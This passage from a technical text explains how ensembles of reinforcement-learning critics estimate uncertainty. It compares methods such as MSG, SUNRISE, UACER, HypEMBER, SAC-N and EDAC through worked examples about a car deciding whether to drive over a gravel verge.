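Training reduces this error by setting μ = μ_Y and σ = 0. The estimate then has the right mean but no uncertainty, even if the target is very uncertain. An ensemble avoids this problem if each critic's target uses that critic's own estimate of the next state's value, because a critic with a high estimate for the verge then also has a high estimate for the lane.

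O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, wrote down how the uncertainty should travel. Their equation has the same form as the Bellman equation, with uncertainty in place of value:

u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + Σ π(a′|s′) P(s′|s, a) u(s′, a′)

The sum runs over next states s′ and next actions a′. Here ν is the local uncertainty about the reward and the next state, π is the policy, and P is the expected transition probability given the data. The equation applies to fixed-length episodes without discounting. With discounting, the last term would be multiplied by γ², because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ².

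O'Donoghue and colleagues proved that the equation has exactly one solution, u, and that u is never smaller than the posterior variance of the Q-value. The proof assumes that the agent cannot return to a state within an episode and that mean rewards lie in a known range. The bound can be loose because ν multiplies the uncertainty about transitions by the square of the largest possible Q-value.

The uncertainty Bellman equation adds variances because adding standard deviations overstates the uncertainty. Suppose one action brings a single reward with variance σ², and another brings ten independent rewards with variance σ²/10 each. After n trials of each action, the uncertainty about both totals is the same, a variance of σ²/n. An agent that sums the ten standard deviations overestimates the second action's uncertainty by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. It would have to try that action ten times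 as often to get the same figure for both. In 500 simulated runs of this example, an agent using the equation identified the better action much sooner than one that summed standard deviations.

### Shared and independent targets

Most ensemble methods do not solve this equation. They rely on the targets to carry uncertainty back, and many of them give every critic the same target. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, compared the two options for offline reinforcement learning. With independent targets, critic i learns towards

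yᵢ = r + γQᵢ(s′, π(s′))

With a shared pessimistic target, every critic learns towards the same lower confidence bound:

y = r + γ[mean of Qᵢ(s′, π(s′)) − spread of Qᵢ(s′, π(s′))]

In both cases the agent ranks actions by the mean minus the spread of the trained critics.

The example of the lane that ends at the verge shows the difference. The five critics assign driving over the verge values of 15, 6, 12, 3 and 14, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4.7. The reward for staying in the lane is −1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

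| Rule | Targets for staying in the lane | Mean | Spread | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12.5, 4.4, 9.8, 1.7, 11.6 | 8.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Shared | 3.8 for all five | 3.8 | 0 | 3.8 |

Both rules give the same lower bound after one step, so an agent that ranks actions by this bound would be equally cautious about the lane under either. But an alarm triggered by the spread between critics would not go off under the shared rule, because the shared target turns their disagreement about the verge into a lower value for the lane that they all agree on.

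The lower bounds also come apart once uncertainty from several places combines. Ghasemipour and colleagues derived both bounds for infinitely wide networks that differ only in their starting weights, with a fixed deterministic policy and no terminal states. Such networks behave like a form of regression whose predictions are weighted sums of the targets. The weights form a matrix C. Each row stands for a next state with the policy's action there, each column stands for a recorded state and action, and an entry gives the change in the row's estimate when the column's target rises by 1. Three more symbols are needed:

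- R is the list of recorded rewards.
- dᵢ is what remains of critic i's random starting output at the next states after fitting the data.
- G = 1 + γC + γ²C² + … + γᵗCᵗ carries effects back through t rounds of updates.

Apart from a term that fades as training continues, provided that γ‖C‖ is below 1, the lower bounds are

Independent: GCR − √E[(G dᵢ)²]

Shared: GCR − G√E[dᵢ²]

E is the average over the critics, and the squares and roots apply to each entry separately. Both rules start from GCR, the value without any pessimism, and differ only in what they subtract from it. With independent targets, the formula multiplies each critic's leftover randomness by G and then measures how much the critics differ. The result is the square root of an average of squares, so it cannot be negative. With a shared target, the formula measures the differences first and then multiplies them by G.

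If raising one target lowers the estimate somewhere else, C has a negative entry, and G may have one too. Suppose the leftover randomness is 1 at one next state and 3 at another, the two are uncorrelated, and the relevant row of G is (1, −0.6). The shared rule subtracts 1 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.8, which raises the estimate by 0.8, so a rule meant to make the agent cautious rewards uncertainty. The independent rule subtracts √(1² + 0.6² × 3²) = 2.1. If the entry were +0.6, the shared rule would subtract 2.8 and the independent rule still 2.1. So when all the entries of G are positive, the shared rule tends to subtract too much, for the same reason that summing standard deviations overstates uncertainty along a chain.

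Ghasemipour and colleagues tested how often the reversal occurs with linear critics on small random datasets of 25 transitions. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different random numbers and discarded runs in which γ‖C‖ was 1 or more. The shared rule gave a bonus to at least one next state in 221 runs, or at least 22% of those that remained. This is weak evidence of how often real tasks are affected, because one such state was enough for a run to count and the states, actions and rewards were pure noise.

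### Independence and ensemble size in the maze tests

Ghasemipour and colleagues built the independent rule into a method called MSG. It trains N separate critics and an actor that maximises the mean of their values minus a multiple of the spread. The multiple was 4 or 8 in the maze tests. An optional term lowers the values of the actor's actions and raises those of actions in the dataset. The researchers found this term necessary for some datasets, such as those with only expert behaviour, where the critics have no data on poor actions to generalise from.

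The hardest tests were the antmaze tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to cross a maze. The dataset contains runs along arbitrary paths, and the only reward is a 1 near the goal, so the agent has to combine pieces of different runs and propagate value estimates back over many steps. IQL was the strongest earlier method in the comparison.

| Task | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
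|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 87.5 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Medium maze (play) | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Large maze (play) | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large maze (diverse) | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

More critics helped in the large mazes and made almost no difference in the small one. The scores of 72.6 and 46.8 on the large play maze come from different settings, because Ghasemipour and colleagues tuned each ensemble size separately. The smaller ensemble used a multiple of 4 and some of the extra term, while the larger one used a multiple of 8 and none of it. But scores in the large mazes also rose with ensemble size in a sweep that tried the same set of settings for 1, 4, 16 and 64 critics, so tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

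Using independent targets mattered more than the number of critics. The code for the three versions (independent targets, a shared lower bound and a shared minimum) differs by two lines. Agents with either kind of shared target failed completely on the harder mazes, with both 4 and 64 critics. On simpler walking and running tasks, four critics with a shared lower bound did worse than a single critic. Four critics with a shared minimum matched MSG, but with 64 critics the shared-minimum scores dropped sharply in 7 of 12 settings, while MSG's stayed stable.

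MSG with 64 separate critic networks trained at 11% of the speed of a single critic. A version with 64 heads on one shared network, the kind of design Bootstrapped DQN uses, trained at 88% of the single-critic speed. But heads that share most of their layers also make many of the same errors, and this version failed in the mazes under most settings.

REDQ trains its ten critics towards a shared target, which uses the lower of two randomly chosen estimates. In a five-critic version of REDQ at the junction, the lower estimate for the verge averages 6.8 over all possible pairs. If we ignore the bonus for randomness, all five critics would therefore settle near −1 + 0.9 × 6.8 = 5.1 for staying in the lane, and their spread would be close to zero. An alarm based on this spread could still detect the verge once the car reaches it, but that may be too late to stop. The theorem about shared targets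 does not cover REDQ exactly, because REDQ uses a random minimum, finite networks and a changing actor. REDQ also collects new data, which can reveal that an estimate was too high. It can therefore achieve good returns even if its spread misses most uncertainty about later states.

### How noisy the spread is

Even critics with independent errors give only a rough reading of the spread when there are few of them. Suppose their estimates for one action are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with variance σ². The sample variance of N draws, computed with N − 1 in the denominator, has a standard deviation of σ²√(2/(N − 1)). Taking the square root halves the relative error, so the relative standard error of the spread is about

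1/√(2(N − 1))

The last column gives the probability that no alarm sounds when the true spread is 4 and the alarm is set to sound for measured spreads above 3.

| Critics | Relative standard error | Probability of a missed alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 41% |
| 10 | 24% | 22% |
| 50 | 10% | under 1% |

Small ensembles also miss alarms because the usual formula for the spread, which divides by N instead of N − 1, underestimates it by an average of 16% with five critics and 8% with ten. Evaluating the same critics again does not help because it gives the same numbers.

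Correlation between critics makes their spread a worse estimate of uncertainty. If ten critics fall into five pairs of near-copies, their spread is as noisy as that of five critics. If every pair of critics has a correlation of 0.75, the spread is about √(1 − 0.75), or half, of each critic's true uncertainty, however many critics there are. Correlation also limits how much extra critics reduce noise in the mean. N critics with pairwise correlation ρ reduce it only as much as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent critics would, which is about 1.8 for ten critics with ρ = 0.5.

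### The cost of diversity

Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) found a drawback to making an ensemble diverse, which they report in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*. They studied ensembles of ten agents that take turns collecting data and store it in one buffer, as the heads of Bootstrapped DQN do. Each agent generates a tenth of the data but learns from all of it. They tested these ensembles on 55 Atari games and four simulated robots.

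In most of the games and on three of the four robots, the individual members did worse than a single agent that had collected all its own data. Combining the ten members, by majority vote in the games and by averaging their actions on the robots, often brought performance back to the single agent's level and sometimes above it. In most games where the combined ensemble beat the single agent, its members were much worse individually. This suggests that much of Bootstrapped DQN's advantage in those games came from voting rather than better exploration.

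Lin and colleagues traced the cause by training pairs of agents on identical batches, with one agent collecting 90% of the data and the other 10%. The agent that collected less scored much lower, because an agent that rarely acts on its own estimates gets few chances to correct its errors. The gap was about as large as the one between single agents and ensemble members, and the two gaps tended to be large in the same games.

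None of the simple remedies worked in every case. A larger replay buffer helped on two of the robots but didn't help in most of the Atari games tested. Smaller ensembles and more shared layers improved the individual members but also made them more alike, so voting helped less.

When disagreement in such an ensemble is used as a warning signal, some of it may come from poor learning on other members' data, even in situations that the buffer covers well. The problem should be smaller in REDQ and MSG, where all the critics evaluate a single shared actor.

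### Priors that leak into the targets

Random priors and independent targets can also interfere with each other. Diaz-Bone and colleagues showed this by writing out the target for a critic with a fixed prior g. The trainable part of the critic learns as if the reward were

r + γg(s′, a′) − g(s, a)

Suppose the true reward is 0, the prior gives 4 for the next action and −3 for the current one, and γ is 0.9. The trainable part then has to fit a spurious reward of 0.9 × 4 − (−3) = 6.6. In principle it can learn to cancel the prior exactly, but these differences are large and unrelated to the task, and bootstrapping spreads the resulting errors through the value estimates.

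Their method, DEVOTE, uses separate networks to estimate value and uncertainty. A base network learns the value from rewards alone. A *corrector* learns to cancel the random prior g by outputting −g for recorded actions. The sum of prior and corrector, or residual, is therefore near zero for familiar actions and stays random for unfamiliar ones. Another network learns the discounted sum of these residuals along the policy's future path, which carries uncertainty back from later states much as the uncertainty Bellman equation does.

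Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested this division on a fixed, half-trained policy that swings up a pole on a cart. They trained only the critics, for two million steps, and sorted test states into familiar and unfamiliar by how often the policy visited similar ones. The uncertainty was nearly the same everywhere with ordinary targets, but with separate networks it was low in familiar states and high in unfamiliar ones. It also tracked the errors in the value estimates more closely with separate networks. On a running robot, the improvement appeared only with priors that vary slowly enough from one state to the next. The value estimates were still poor in some rarely visited states.

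The type of prior also matters. In a one-dimensional test, the usual random networks were almost straight lines over the range tested. Training that cancelled such a prior at two clusters of data therefore nearly cancelled it in the gap between them, and the spread collapsed there as it did without a prior. Diaz-Bone and colleagues replaced these networks with sums of random cosine waves, which vary between the clusters. They compared the options on eight standard regression datasets, holding out a middle section of each. The AUC here is the probability that a badly predicted point from the held-out section gets a higher uncertainty score than a point from the familiar range, and 0.5 is chance.

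| Source of the spread | AUC for unfamiliar points | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ensemble, no prior | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Ordinary random-network priors | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Cosine priors | 0.844 | 0.176 |

The cosine priors were best at detecting unfamiliar points, but the plain ensemble's spread matched the size of the errors better. One likely reason is that the prior-based scores in this test used only the locations of the training points, not the correct answers, so they could measure distance from the data but not how hard the function was to predict. The choice of ensemble might therefore depend on whether a designer wants to detect unfamiliar actions or to know how wrong an estimate is. DEVOTE has no theoretical guarantee for either purpose, and its tests used compact state descriptions such as positions and speeds, not camera images.

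### A guarantee from split data

Cassel and Rosenberg (2026), in *Quantile of Means*, proved a guarantee for an ensemble, but under much narrower conditions. Their agent minimises losses instead of maximising rewards, and it explores by acting on estimates that are deliberately too low. It splits the records for each state and action into B separate batches, computes an average loss for each batch, and takes one of the lowest averages. To compute each average, it divides the total loss by one more than the number of records, which makes the result slightly lower.

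The proof uses the fact that, for non-negative random quantities, an average adjusted in this way falls below the true mean with a probability of at least 1/13, whatever the distribution. The batches share no data, so their errors are independent, and it is very unlikely that fewer than 1 in 65 of the batch averages fall below the mean. If the number of batches B is at least 26 log(1/δ), the average 1/65 of the way up the sorted list is therefore below the true mean with probability 1 − δ. For δ = 0.01, this requires 120 batches, and the agent uses the second-lowest average.

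Cassel and Rosenberg extended this result to whole episodes and bounded the *regret*, the total extra loss compared with the best policy. For S states, A actions, H steps per episode and K episodes, the main term grows at worst as √(H³SAK), which no algorithm can improve on by more than logarithmic factors. However, the constants are large, and the bound also contains a term of 1,924H³S²A times further logarithmic factors. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, this term exceeds the largest possible regret until the agent has run more than seven billion episodes. The result's practical value is therefore its explanation of why ensembles can guide exploration.

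This method has a shared target because all the batches use the same value for the next state. It stores values in a table, which lets it avoid the reversal that Ghasemipour and colleagues found. Each batch's estimate is an average of next-state values with non-negative weights, so lowering a next-state value cannot raise the estimate. The proof uses this property at every step. Neural networks lack it because lowering a target in one place can raise an estimate elsewhere. The theorem also requires a finite set of states, episodes of fixed length, and non-negative losses with a known limit on their total. Cassel and Rosenberg leave open whether the approach extends to function approximation, which includes every neural-network critic.

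## SUNRISE: giving uncertain targets less weight and trying uncertain actions

SUNRISE is a reinforcement-learning method that uses disagreement among an ensemble of critics in two ways. When training the critics, it gives less weight to targets on which they disagree, and when collecting data, it favours actions on which they disagree. In *SUNRISE*, Lee, Laskin and colleagues (2021) added both rules to soft actor-critic for simulated robots and to Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network, for Atari games.

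### One training cycle

The version for robots works as follows.

1. The agent creates five actors and five critics with different random weights, a target copy of each critic, and one replay buffer for all of them.
2. In each state, every actor proposes an action. All five critics score all five proposals, and the agent takes the one with the highest mean plus λ times the spread.
3. The agent stores the result with five random flags, one for each actor-critic pair. Each flag equals 1 with probability β.
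4. It draws a batch of records. For each record, actor i picks an action a′ in the next state, and critic i gets its own target, yᵢ = r + γ[Qᵢ(s′, a′) − α log πᵢ(a′|s′)].
5. It computes a weight w from the spread of the five target copies at s′ and a′.
6. Critic i takes a step that reduces w(Qᵢ(s, a) − yᵢ)², and actor i takes a step that raises critic i's estimate plus the bonus for randomness. Pair i skips any record for which its flag is 0.

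The flags are bootstrap masks, which Bootstrapped DQN also uses. Lee and colleagues tried β = 0.5 and β = 1, and usually got better results with β = 1, which switches the masks off. They suggest that splitting the data slows learning and that the critics differ enough without it.

Because the targets are independent, uncertainty about the gravel verge can propagate to the estimates for the lane that leads to it. But each critic also evaluates its own actor, so some of the critics' disagreement may come from differences between the five policies rather than a lack of data.

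### How much less weight an uncertain target gets

Lee and colleagues call step 6 a *weighted Bellman backup*. The weight is

w = sigmoid(−Tσ) + 0.5, where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here σ is the spread and T, the temperature, sets how quickly the weight falls. The weight is 1 when the critics agree exactly and approaches 0.5 as the spread grows, so even the most uncertain record counts at least half as much as the most trusted one. Lee and colleagues found that this minimum kept training stable.

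Suppose the next action is A from the five-critic example, slowing down behind the van, which has a spread of 0.14. With T = 10, sigmoid(−1.4) is about 0.20, so the weight is about 0.70. If the next action is B, driving over the verge, the spread is 4.7 and the weight is about 0.50.

| Next action | Spread | T = 1 | T = 10 | T = 20 | T = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (slow down) | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
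| B (gravel verge) | 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Lee and colleagues tried temperatures of 10, 20 and 50 on one set of robot tasks. At T = 50, the weight no longer distinguishes A from B. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as multiplying T by ten, so a temperature that suits one task can be useless on another. The weight would also be a poor warning of large spreads, because at T = 10 it only falls from 0.51 for a spread of 0.5 to 0.50 for any spread above 1.

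Giving some records less weight need not change what a critic finally learns. *WIMLE* (2026), a paper on agents that learn a model of their environment, includes a lemma that any strictly positive weight on states and actions leaves the solution of the Bellman equation unchanged. SUNRISE's weight, however, depends on the *next* state and action. Suppose an action leads equally often to a familiar state worth 10 and an unfamiliar one worth −10, with weights of 0.7 and 0.5. Ignoring rewards and discounting, the true average is 0, but the weighted average is (0.7 × 10 − 0.5 × 10)/1.2 ≈ 1.7, so the critic overrates the action. This bias disappears if what follows each action is fully predictable.

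According to a second lemma in *WIMLE*, weights proportional to 1/σ² give linear critics the least variable estimate of any linear unbiased method. Under that rule, a target that depends on A would get about 1,100 times the weight of one that depends on B, compared with 1.4 times under SUNRISE at T = 10. *Generalized Gaussian Temporal Difference Error for Uncertainty-aware Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a 2022 method that comes closer to this rule. It adds a constant to the variance across critics so that a few records don't dominate, divides by the result, and rescales the weights within each batch. Its weights should depend much less on the scale of the rewards than SUNRISE's do.

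### Adding the spread when choosing actions

The rule for collecting data comes from *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles* (Chen, Sidor and colleagues, 2017). UCB stands for *upper confidence bound*, an optimistic estimate that the true value is unlikely to exceed. In simple problems such as choosing between slot machines, researchers can prove how far above the average estimate this bound has to be. No such proof exists for neural networks, so designers tune the margin by adjusting λ.

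Chen, Sidor and colleagues tested ten critics with λ = 0.1 on 49 Atari games, running each game only twice. They compared their agent with Double DQN, Bootstrapped DQN and an ensemble that chose actions by majority vote, and it scored highest in 30 games. In the five games with sparse rewards, where exploration should matter most, it scored highest in only two, the same number as majority voting.

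In the five-critic example, A and B both have a mean of 10, so any positive λ selects the verge and any negative λ selects slowing down. In the last column, every estimate for B is 3 points lower, which shows how λ trades value against uncertainty.

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of B with a mean of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9.9 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
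| 1 | 10.1 | 14.7 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 11.4 | 56.9 | 53.9 |

If B has a mean of 7, it ranks above A once λ exceeds 0.66. Lee and colleagues tried values of 1, 5 and 10 on the robots. At λ = 10, the car in this example would choose the verge even if the critics' mean estimate for it were −35, compared with −8 for pulling out in front of the lorry.

### Why one number works in opposite directions

If the critics disagree about the verge, their estimates for it are probably wrong, and so are the targets for the lane that leads there. Giving those targets less weight reduces the effect of their errors on what the critics learn.

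Driving over the verge, by contrast, produces an observed reward and a real next state. The critics can then correct their estimates, which reduces the spread and restores weight to targets that depend on the verge. The two rules therefore complement each other during training, provided that bad outcomes are tolerable, as they are in a simulator, where a car that lands in a ditch only incurs a penalty in the reward.

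Once a deployed car has stopped learning, it gains nothing from testing the verge, so it no longer needs the bonus for uncertain actions. SUNRISE drops the bonus during evaluation. In robot tasks it averages the five actors' actions, and in Atari games it picks the action with the highest mean Q-value. Both methods ignore how much the Q-functions disagree. Averaging actions can also be dangerous, because if about half the actors would pass an obstacle on the left and the rest on the right, the average action steers into it.

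An engineer who wants the deployed agent to be cautious when spread is high therefore has to change how it chooses actions. The agent should score each action by its mean Q-value minus a multiple of the spread. Some action will always score highest, even when all of them are uncertain, so the agent also needs a limit on spread beyond which it takes a fallback action or asks for help. The engineer has to set that limit from measured errors, because a λ that helped exploration doesn't show how much uncertainty is safe.

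### What the SUNRISE experiments measured

Lee and colleagues first compared SUNRISE with SAC on five simulated robots after 200,000 time steps. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the return over ten runs.

| Task | SAC | SUNRISE |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 4,474 ± 701 | 4,502 ± 444 |
| Walker | 300 ± 922 | 1,237 ± 1,124 |
| Hopper | 1,781 ± 737 | 2,643 ± 472 |
| Ant | 980 ± 253 | 1,502 ± 484 |
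| SlimHumanoid | 1,372 ± 473 | 1,927 ± 375 |

SUNRISE gained about 40% to 50% on the last three robots and almost nothing on Cheetah. The Walker scores vary too much between runs for a precise comparison. Methods that plan with a learned model still scored higher on Ant (2,330) and SlimHumanoid (2,055). Some of SUNRISE's advantage may come from tuning, because Lee and colleagues chose the best of several values of T, β and λ but did not change the underlying algorithm's settings.

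On six robot tasks with camera images, each measured after 100,000 and 500,000 steps, SUNRISE beat the single agent it was built on in 11 of 12 comparisons. On Atari, with 100,000 interactions per game and three runs, it scored higher than Rainbow in 23 of 26 games. In BankHeist, for example, the score rose from 98 to 267.

To test the weighted backups separately, Lee and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every training reward and evaluated the agents on the true rewards. The weights helped SUNRISE learn faster and reach higher returns, especially on the SlimHumanoid robot. When the researchers increased the noise on that robot, random weights between 0.5 and 1 did worse than SUNRISE's weights, so the gain did not come merely from varying the size of the updates. The noise was equally strong in every state, so this experiment tests learning from unreliable rewards,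 not the detection of unfamiliar actions.

The exploration test used one task, swinging up a pole on a cart with sparse rewards. SUNRISE learned much faster with the spread bonus than when it picked one actor at random for each episode. Returns on Ant rose as the ensemble grew but levelled off at about five pairs, and the other robots showed a similar trend. On SlimHumanoid, a single agent with larger networks and five updates per step did not match SUNRISE, so extra computation alone does not explain SUNRISE's advantage.

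These experiments all measured returns. None let the agent refuse an action, and none checked whether a high spread came before a fall or other harm. Lee and colleagues' direct evidence that spread reflects uncertainty is a toy regression, in which ten networks fitted twenty points on a cubic curve and disagreed more away from the data. Those networks trained with masks at β = 0.3, but most of the best agents used no masks, so the example does not show how the agents' own critics behaved.

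### UACER: optimism inside the targets

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, moved the spread bonus from the choice of actions into the targets. They trained robots against an adversary, a second agent that learns to push the robot off balance. The robot has one actor and five critics, which all learn towards a shared target based on

Q̄ + β(n)σ, with β(n) = 0.85e^(−3n/N) + 0.15

Here n is the current round of training, N is the total number of rounds (200), and β is a bonus multiplier, unrelated to SUNRISE's masks. The multiplier falls from 1 to about 0.19, so the estimate stays optimistic throughout training. The actor also learns from this estimate. Because the critics share a target, Wu and colleagues kept them different by giving them different starting weights and randomly chosen activation functions, the formulas that transform signals inside a network.

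After training, they froze each robot's policy and trained a new adversary against it. The scores are mean returns over five runs.

| Task | Best earlier adversarial method | UACER |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, sparse rewards | 111 | 335 |
| Walker | 258 | 342 |
| Hopper | 15 | 97 |
| Cheetah | 293 | 313 |

UACER also did better than three pessimistic versions of itself, two that subtracted a multiple of the spread and one that took the minimum over the critics. Pessimism during training can keep an agent from learning to recover from a push, so a policy can withstand disturbances without being trained to avoid uncertain actions. Adding critics beyond about five didn't improve performance and sometimes reduced it.

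The accompanying theorem gives weaker support than the experiments. According to the theorem, the error of the combined estimate shrinks to zero as training continues and the final multiplier approaches zero. But the proof treats the average of the critics as exactly right because each critic is right on average. The mean of five independent critics, each with a standard deviation of σ, still has a standard error of about 0.45σ.

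### HypEMBER: reversing the sign at deployment

HypEMBER, the method in *HYPEMBER* (Botteghi, Fasel and colleagues, 2026), trains five actor-critic pairs with SUNRISE's target weighting and spread bonus. After training, it subtracts the spread instead of adding it, which SUNRISE does not do. It takes the action with the highest mean minus λ times the spread, with λ = 0.25. Separate networks, called *hypernetworks*, generate the weights of the actors and critics from the current state and the physical properties of the system.

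A λ of 0.25 is mild. In the five-critic example, it gives slowing down a score of 9.96 and the verge 8.8, but the verge would have the higher score if its mean rose by 1.2 points.

Botteghi and colleagues trained agents under ideal conditions and tested them with noisy sensors, wrong physical parameters, or both. One task was to stabilize a chaotic system governed by an equation that describes flame fronts, among other things. The other was to steer a particle through two swirling currents. The table gives the rewards from one example of each task. Rewards closer to zero are better.

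| Condition | Chaotic equation: HypEMBER | Chaotic equation: SUNRISE | Currents: HypEMBER | Currents: SUNRISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | −53.6 | −59.4 | −9.75 | −8.80 |
| Noisy sensors | −67.1 | −70.8 | −315.9 | −629.8 |
| Wrong parameters | −61.1 | −73.7 | −9.12 | −8.31 |
| Both | −76.7 | −84.7 | −307.8 | −631.4 |

These differences reflect both the hypernetworks and the new way of choosing actions. In broader tests with five training runs and 20 episodes per run, Botteghi and colleagues compared ways of choosing actions within HypEMBER. On the chaotic equation, subtracting the spread helped when the sensors were noisy, with or without wrong parameters, but not when only the parameters were wrong. A likely reason is that a wrong parameter value may still have appeared in the critics' training data, so it isn't unfamiliar to them. In the currents, subtracting the spread helped only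 slightly.

The spread rose when the sensors became noisy, while the mean estimate fell. Even without noise, the spread was highest where the current was fastest and a wrong move would carry the particle furthest off course. Botteghi and colleagues mapped this pattern but did not test whether the spread was higher before the episodes that went badly.

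## SAC-N and EDAC: penalising actions on which critics disagree

SAC-N and EDAC are offline reinforcement learning methods that score each action by the lowest estimate in a critic ensemble, which penalises actions on which the critics disagree. EDAC also trains the critics to disagree about actions close to those in the dataset. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) introduced both methods and showed that they achieve high returns. The experiments provide less evidence on whether the spread of the critics' estimates could serve as a warning that an action is risky.

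### Errors that no new data corrects

Suppose the car learns from recordings of cautious drivers who never drove over the gravel verge. Its critic values the verge at 10, but the true value is −20 because the gravel hides a ditch. If the agent could still experiment, its actor would choose the verge, the car would land in the ditch, and the low reward would correct the estimate. An offline actor also learns to prefer the verge, but no new data corrects the estimate. The error then spreads to earlier actions through the critic's training targets. With a reward of −1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the target for the lane that leads to the verge is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, when it should be −19.

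An and colleagues ran their tests on D4RL, a benchmark of fixed datasets that come mostly from simulated robots. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches an expert policy trained by interacting with the environment. The hopper-medium dataset records a million steps of a one-legged robot controlled by a policy about a third as good as the expert. Ordinary soft actor-critic (SAC), which has two critics, scored 0.8 on this dataset. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, scored 54.1.

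Most earlier remedies kept the policy close to the recorded actions or lowered the estimated value of other actions. CQL, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, lowers the estimates of actions that the critic currently rates highly and raises those of recorded actions. An and colleagues objected that such methods discourage every unrecorded action, even one whose value the critics can predict well. They wanted the penalty to depend on how uncertain the estimate is.

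### The lowest of N estimates

SAC-N makes one change to SAC, which is to raise the number of critics from two to N. Every critic i learns by reducing the average of (Qᵢ(s, a) − y)² over the dataset, with the shared target

y = r + γ[min over j of Qⱼ(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)]

The minimum runs over the target copies of all N critics, a′ comes from the current policy, and the last term is SAC's bonus for randomness. The actor learns by raising the average of

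min over j of Qⱼ(s, a) − α log π(a|s)

for states s from the dataset and its own actions a. REDQ's actor, by contrast, learns from the mean of all the critics.

How large a penalty the minimum imposes depends on N. If the N estimates are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, their expected minimum is approximately

m − c(N)σ, where c(N) = Φ⁻¹[(N − π/8)/(N − π/4 + 1)]

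Here π is the number 3.14…, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. The table applies the formula to two actions from the five-critic example, slowing down (σ = 0.14) and driving over the verge (σ = 4.7). Both have a mean of 10.

| Critics (N) | c(N) | Expected minimum, slowing down | Expected minimum, verge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 9.9 | 7.2 |
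| 10 | 1.56 | 9.8 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 9.7 | −0.6 |
| 500 | 3.03 | 9.6 | −4.2 |

For two critics, the minimum is also exactly the mean minus one *measured* spread. The two statements agree because the measured spread of two draws averages only 0.56σ.

Adding critics therefore makes the value estimate more cautious as well as more precise, as in Maxmin Q-learning. Going from 10 critics to 500 roughly doubles the penalty, even if the task doesn't require more caution. Subtracting a fixed multiple of the critics' spread from their mean would separate the choice of penalty size from the choice of how many critics to use.

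The formula also assumes that the critics' errors are independent. Correlation reduces the penalty by the same factor as it reduces the spread between critics. At a correlation of 0.75, the penalty from 500 critics is only about 1.5σ, slightly less than from ten independent critics.

### Spread on recorded and random actions

To test whether the penalty falls on unfamiliar actions, An and colleagues trained SAC-N with ten critics on halfcheetah-medium, a dataset from a two-legged running robot. At states from the dataset, they compared actions from the policy that collected the data with actions drawn uniformly at random. For each group, they measured the spread of the critics' estimates and the penalty, which is the mean estimate minus the minimum.

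Both were larger for random actions throughout training, and they rose and fell together, as the formula predicts. The gap in the penalty between the two groups also widened with N. This is direct evidence that spread responds to unfamiliar actions, but the test was easy. Most random actions lie far from anything a trained policy does, while an actor improving on the dataset usually moves away from the recorded actions in small steps. The states were all familiar too, so the result does not cover a car in an unfamiliar state.

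### Why one dataset needed 500 critics

SAC-N needed only 10 critics on halfcheetah-medium but 500 on hopper-medium. An and colleagues looked for the cause of this difference in the critics' *action-gradients*. A critic's action-gradient gives the rate at which its estimate changes with each component of the action, and points in the direction in which the estimate rises fastest. They compared gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. SAC-N did worse on hopper-medium when the gradients were more similar.

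A short calculation connects the gradients to the spread. Suppose all the critics agree on the value Q(s, a) of a recorded action, as training encourages them to, and let gⱼ be critic j's gradient there. A step of length k in direction w leads to an unrecorded action, for which critic j estimates approximately

Qⱼ(s, a + kw) ≈ Q(s, a) + k⟨w, gⱼ⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which measures how far gⱼ points along w. Since Q(s, a) is the same for every critic, only the second term varies:

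Var[Qⱼ(s, a + kw)] ≈ k² wᵀ Var(g) w

Var(g) is the covariance matrix of the gradients. If the variance in some direction is small, the critics nearly agree on the value of actions in that direction, although none of them was trained on data there.

Proposition 1 puts a limit on the variance in the direction where the critics agree most. It assumes that each gradient has length 1, that the estimates are linear near the recorded action, and that the least similar pair of gradients has a cosine similarity of 1 − ε. For an action with d components, the variance in that direction is at most

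(1/d) · ((N − 1)/N) · k²ε

The proof has three steps:

1. For gradients of length 1, the variances in all d perpendicular directions add up to 1 − ‖ḡ‖², where ḡ is the average gradient.
2. Every pair has a cosine similarity of at least 1 − ε, so ‖ḡ‖² is at least 1 − ε(N − 1)/N. The total variance is therefore at most ε(N − 1)/N.
3. The smallest of the d variances cannot exceed their average, which is the total divided by d.

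In this example, a car's action has two components, acceleration and steering, and three critics give the same value estimate for a recorded action. In the aligned case, their gradients point towards more acceleration, each 10° from the next. In the diverse case, the gradients are 120° apart. The table shows how the three estimates change after a step of length 1.

| Gradients | Step | Changes in the estimates | Spread | Change in the minimum |
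|---|---|---|---|---|
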